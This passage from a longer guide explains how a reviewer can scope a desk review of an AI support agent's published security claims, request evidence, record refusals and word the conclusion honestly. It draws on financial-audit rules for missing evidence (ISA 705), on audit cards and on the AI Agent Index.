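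If an entry reads "None found", a buyer can ask the developer for a report. If it reads "None", the buyer knows there isn't one and can decide whether to pay for a test. The two entries are easy to confuse, and even the Index's own chart of all 1,350 fields shows both in the same shade of grey.

Disclosures can also contain too little detail to be useful. A firm called PacketLabs was hired to try to break into HubSpot's Breeze (a penetration test), but Staufer and colleagues found no account of the method or the results. Customers therefore can't tell whether the testers tried prompt injection or looked only at the website.

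The hypothetical retailer's support agent would not qualify for the Index, which covers publicly available, general-purpose products, though the platform used to build it might. The platform's entry would not describe the retailer's own settings, because the researchers assessed the most capable agent that a customer could readily configure on each platform. A reviewer would have to start with whatever the retailer has published about its settings.

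### Turning a summary into claims

A reviewer can set the scope of an audit in seven steps:

1. Identify the product, its version and the date, and save a copy of every page used.
2. Split the summary into claims that could each be true or false separately.
3. Mark each claim as testable from outside, checkable only with the operator's evidence, or too vague to check.
4. List the assumptions needed to read the summary as a description of the agent in use.
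5. Ask the operator for the missing evidence.
6. Record what the operator supplies, refuses or ignores.
7. Word the conclusion so that it claims no more than the evidence supports.

Suppose the retailer's help page reads: "Our support assistant sees only your own orders. Refunds above £100 need approval. An independent firm tests it every year." These 20 words contain at least seven claims. The page gives no version number, so the reviewer saves a copy and records the date, 2 March 2026.

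| Claim | Mark | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent tells customers only about their own orders | Testable from outside | A reply containing a stranger's order would disprove it |
| 2. The agent's account can open only the current customer's orders | Operator's evidence | The account's rights in the order system |
| 3. The agent cannot pay a refund above £100 immediately | Testable from outside | An immediate refund on a genuine £150 claim would disprove it |
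| 4. A person approves each refund above £100 | Operator's evidence | The payment rule and records of approvals |
| 5. A firm tests the agent every year | Operator's evidence | Dated reports from at least two years |
| 6. The firm is independent | Too vague | Who pays the firm, and what else it sells to the retailer |
| 7. The tests cover the agent's security | Too vague | A list of the systems and attacks that the firm tested |

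The first two claims come from the word "sees". Whoever wrote the page may have meant only that the agent doesn't discuss other people's orders, but a customer could reasonably think the agent has no access to them. At the retailer, the second claim is false, though outside tests might never reveal that.

In a desk review, the reviewer marks a claim "testable from outside" to show a later auditor where a test would be useful, whether or not anyone has tested the claim. A claim that is too vague can move to another category once the operator explains it. For example, if the retailer said that the firm attacks the agent with hidden instructions every January, the reviewer could ask for the January report.

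### Assumptions and omissions

When relying on the help page, the reviewer assumes that the page describes the agent now answering customers, that "orders" includes names and addresses, and that "it" in the page's last sentence means the agent. If "it" meant the retailer's whole website, the annual test might never have covered the agent.

The reviewer also assumes that somebody checked the page against the real settings. The retailer's internal documentation incorrectly describes the agent's account as limited to one customer's orders, and an employee could have copied that claim onto the page in good faith.

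The retailer also chose what to mention, and its page leaves out refunds of £100 or less and the addresses the agent can email. Every claim on the page could be true while someone repeatedly collected £99 refunds. To find such omissions, the reviewer can use David C's rule of imagining the worst an attacker could do with the agent's tools. A customer knows that the agent sends replies and pays small refunds, so the reviewer can ask about both without inside information.

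The reviewer can now write a scope statement:

> This desk review covers seven claims about the retailer's customer support agent, taken from the retailer's help page on 2 March 2026. It also covers refunds of £100 or less and the addresses the agent can email. The retailer gives no version number for the agent. The reviewer will read public documents and request evidence from the retailer, but will not test the agent, log in to its systems or examine the underlying model. The findings will no longer apply if the retailer changes the model, tools, permissions or approval rules.

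Without the last sentence, the retailer could still be quoting the review two years later, after replacing the agent.

### Asking for the missing evidence

An evidence request should name a particular record and say which claim it would help settle. "Please send information about your security" invites a brochure. The reviewer might instead send the retailer five requests and, like the Index, allow four weeks for a reply:

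1. For claim 2, a dated list of what the agent's account can open in the order system, or a short video call in which an engineer displays it.
2. For claims 3 and 4, the payment rule for refunds above £100, and the approval records for 20 refunds that the reviewer picks from a numbered list, with customers' names removed.
3. For claims 5 to 7, the two most recent test reports, or at least the pages that give the firm's name, the dates, who paid, and what the firm tested.
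4. Any limit on the number or total value of refunds of £100 or less.
5. Any restriction on the addresses the agent can email.

Offering an alternative makes it harder for the retailer to refuse everything on grounds of confidentiality. The retailer may have a good reason to keep a list of unfixed flaws private, but that reason doesn't apply to the date of the test.

Suppose the retailer has replied to some of the requests by the deadline.

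| Request | The retailer's reply | How the reviewer records it |
|---|---|---|
| Account's rights | "We do not share security settings" | Refused; claim 2 not established |
| Refund rule and approvals | A screenshot of the rule, but no approval records | Partial evidence for claim 3; claim 4 not established |
| Test reports | No reply | No response; claims 5 to 7 not established |
| Limit on small refunds | "There is no limit" | Absence confirmed by the retailer |
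| Email restrictions | "The agent replies to customers" | Unclear answer; question remains open |

The most useful reply is the admission that small refunds have no limit, because it gives the reviewer a weakness to report that they had no information about before. The reply about email sounds reassuring but leaves open whether the agent can also write to anyone else.

A refusal does not show that a claim is false. A retailer with a properly restricted account might also refuse to describe it, perhaps because its lawyers refuse all such requests. The reviewer should record the date, the reason given and any alternative offered, so that readers can distinguish a considered refusal from an unanswered email.

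### Wording the conclusion

After this exchange, a careless reviewer might write:

> An independent review confirms that the retailer's support agent protects customers' orders, requires approval for large refunds and undergoes annual security testing.

The reviewer has confirmed none of this. The sentence repeats the retailer's claims and adds the word "confirms". A corrected version would read:

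> The retailer says its support agent sees only the customer's own orders. It declined to show the reviewer the account's permissions, so the reviewer does not know whether this is true. A screenshot supports the claim that the payment system holds refunds above £100, but the reviewer did not see the rule in operation or any record of a person approving a refund. The reviewer found no public evidence of an annual test, and the retailer did not reply to a request for the reports. The retailer said it does not limit the number of smaller refunds. The reviewer expresses no opinion on whether the agent is secure.

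The corrected version is much less useful for advertising. It also avoids the opposite mistake of saying that nobody tests the agent, since the reviewer doesn't know that either.

### How financial auditors treat missing evidence

Financial auditors often have to report on a company that has lost or withheld some of its records. The international rules for this are in *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, which South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA, publishes. IAASA's Irish edition, *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)*, has the same rules on missing evidence and applies to accounting periods starting on or after 15 December 2026.

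An auditor who can't get enough evidence has to judge how much damage an undetected error could do. If the possible effects are material (large enough to matter) but not pervasive, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts "except for the possible effects" of the missing evidence. If the effects could be both material and pervasive, the auditor gives a disclaimer of opinion, which states that the auditor has no basis for an opinion. Effects are pervasive if they aren't confined to particular items in the accounts, could affect a substantial proportion of the accounts, or concern disclosures that readers need to understand the accounts as a whole.

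Two of IRBA's model reports show the difference between a qualified opinion and a disclaimer. In the first, a company owns part of a foreign business, and the auditor can't see that business's financial information or speak to its managers. The possible effects are not pervasive, so the auditor qualifies the opinion. In the second, the auditor can't speak to the managers of a joint venture that makes up more than 90% of the company's net assets, and disclaims an opinion.

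Auditors call the missing evidence a scope limitation. It may result from the timing of the audit, restrictions imposed by managers, or events outside the company's control, such as the destruction of records. If an auditor can't carry out one check but another provides enough evidence, that isn't a scope limitation. If the retailer refused to send a list of its agent's permissions but let the reviewer watch an engineer display them, the refusal might not matter.

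When managers seriously restrict an audit after the auditor has accepted the job, the auditor must ask them to remove the restriction. If they refuse, the auditor normally tells the board and looks for other evidence. If there still isn't enough evidence and the possible effects are pervasive, the auditor must withdraw if that is practicable and legal, and otherwise disclaim an opinion. The auditor may also reconsider the risk of fraud, since managers who block a check may have something to hide.

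These rules were written for financial accounts, but their reasoning applies fairly well to agents. Suppose the retailer let a reviewer inspect everything except one week of refund logs, which it had lost. The reviewer could give a conclusion with an exception for that week. If the retailer withheld the permissions of the account that opens every customer's orders, a disclaimer would be more appropriate, because those permissions affect almost every conclusion about customers' data.

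A reviewer who relies only on the retailer's help page would nearly always have to disclaim an opinion on whether the agent is secure, but can still reach a firm conclusion about what the retailer has published. A financial auditor who disclaims an opinion must write that they were "engaged to audit" the accounts, because "have audited" would overstate the work done. For the same reason, the reviewer should call the work a desk review rather than an audit.

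The wording rules are strict because readers look for reassurance. Auditors may not introduce a qualification with "subject to", which is not clear or forceful enough according to IRBA's text. An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole can't, in the same report, give a clean opinion on one part of them under the same accounting rules. The report normally can't discuss other key matters from the audit either, because the extra detail could make the accounts seem more credible than they are. The reviewer of the retailer's agent should be similarly careful with the screenshot of the refund rule, because a heading such as "Refund controls: satisfactory" would be easy to quote without the disclaimer.

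Withdrawing from an audit works less well for AI agents than for financial accounts. A company that needs audited accounts has a problem if its auditor leaves, but the retailer can carry on without a desk review. If the reviewer withdrew because the retailer refused to cooperate, customers would never hear about the refusal. Publishing a disclaimer with the reasons would usually be more informative for them.

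### Audit cards

AI auditors have no equally established rules for reporting what they could and couldn't see. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard form for this, which an auditor could publish separately or include in an existing report. It has six parts, and throughout it auditors should justify their choices, state their assumptions and acknowledge the limitations. For the retailer's desk review, a short card might look like this:

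| Part of the card | Entry for the retailer's desk review |
|---|---|
| Who the auditors are | One consultant with experience of testing web applications |
| What they evaluate | Seven claims from the help page on 2 March 2026, plus small refunds and email; findings lapse if the retailer changes the model, tools, permissions or approval rules |
| How they evaluate it | Reading public documents and making five written requests, without tests |
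| Access and resources | No access to the agent's account, instructions or logs; one screenshot from the retailer; three days of work |
| Integrity | A consumer group chose the consultant and paid a fixed fee |
| Review and communication | A second consultant checked the draft, and readers can email corrections |

The access entry would be useful even to someone who read nothing else, since it shows that the consultant never saw the agent's permissions.

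Staufer and colleagues examined 20 evaluation reports on leading AI systems from 2023 to 2025. Only seven specified the auditors' resources, such as their access to the model, computing power or time. Three described how the auditors were chosen, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and those descriptions mostly concerned people hired for comparison with the AI. None stated what would make its findings obsolete. The reports described what was evaluated more fully, scoring an average of 1.25 out of 2, compared with 0.35 for access.

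Of 21 governance frameworks, including rules and company policies, only two required or recommended disclosing auditors' access and resources. The reports and frameworks predate the embedded assessments of 2026, so current practice may be better. The Hugging Face report, for example, describes the investigators' access in detail.

The scores measure how fully a report describes its methods, so a bad audit can still score well if it is well documented. An auditor who had no outside review could get full marks for that item by saying so and explaining why. Staufer and colleagues also acknowledge that cards take time to complete and that readers may have no way to check the answers. For example, a reader could not tell from the card if the retailer had secretly paid the consultant.

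### Whether a desk review helps marketing

A desk review may benefit the retailer more than its customers. The retailer can put "independently reviewed" on its website even if the review reached no conclusion about security, and few customers will read the scope statement. The review also presents the retailer's claims in a neutral-looking table under a reviewer's name. A retailer that spent its money on a good help page could look safer than one that spent it on restricting its agent's account.

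Staufer and colleagues warn in their Index paper that a company could quote their entries selectively to make inadequate safety measures seem legitimate. They try to prevent this by distinguishing "None found" from "None", explaining their entries and publishing the whole Index. This helps readers who check the source, but does little for a customer who sees only the company's quotation.

The main argument for desk reviews is that listing missing evidence makes unsupported claims easier to spot. Staufer told the University of Cambridge that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by focusing on the underlying model while disclosing little about the agent built on it. Someone reading one developer's polished safety page might not notice this, but a table of 30 agents makes the gaps obvious, and a buyer can use the empty fields as a list of questions.

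It is less clear whether this exposure changes what companies do. Most did not respond when the Index's researchers gave them four weeks to correct their entries. The 2024 and 2025 editions both found that developers shared too little about safety, but only nine fields stayed the same between them, so it is hard to tell whether disclosure improved. Desk reviews can also give companies a reason to be vague. If the retailer replaced its three sentences with "we take security seriously", a reviewer would have almost nothing to disprove.

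Desk reviews seem worth doing if the reviewer gives the gaps as much prominence as the claims. A score or badge would undermine this, because the retailer could display it without the list of unanswered requests. The reviewer could instead allow the retailer to quote the conclusion only in full, including the statement that it refused to show the account's permissions. The retailer would then have a reason to show the permissions, at least if it believed its help page was accurate.
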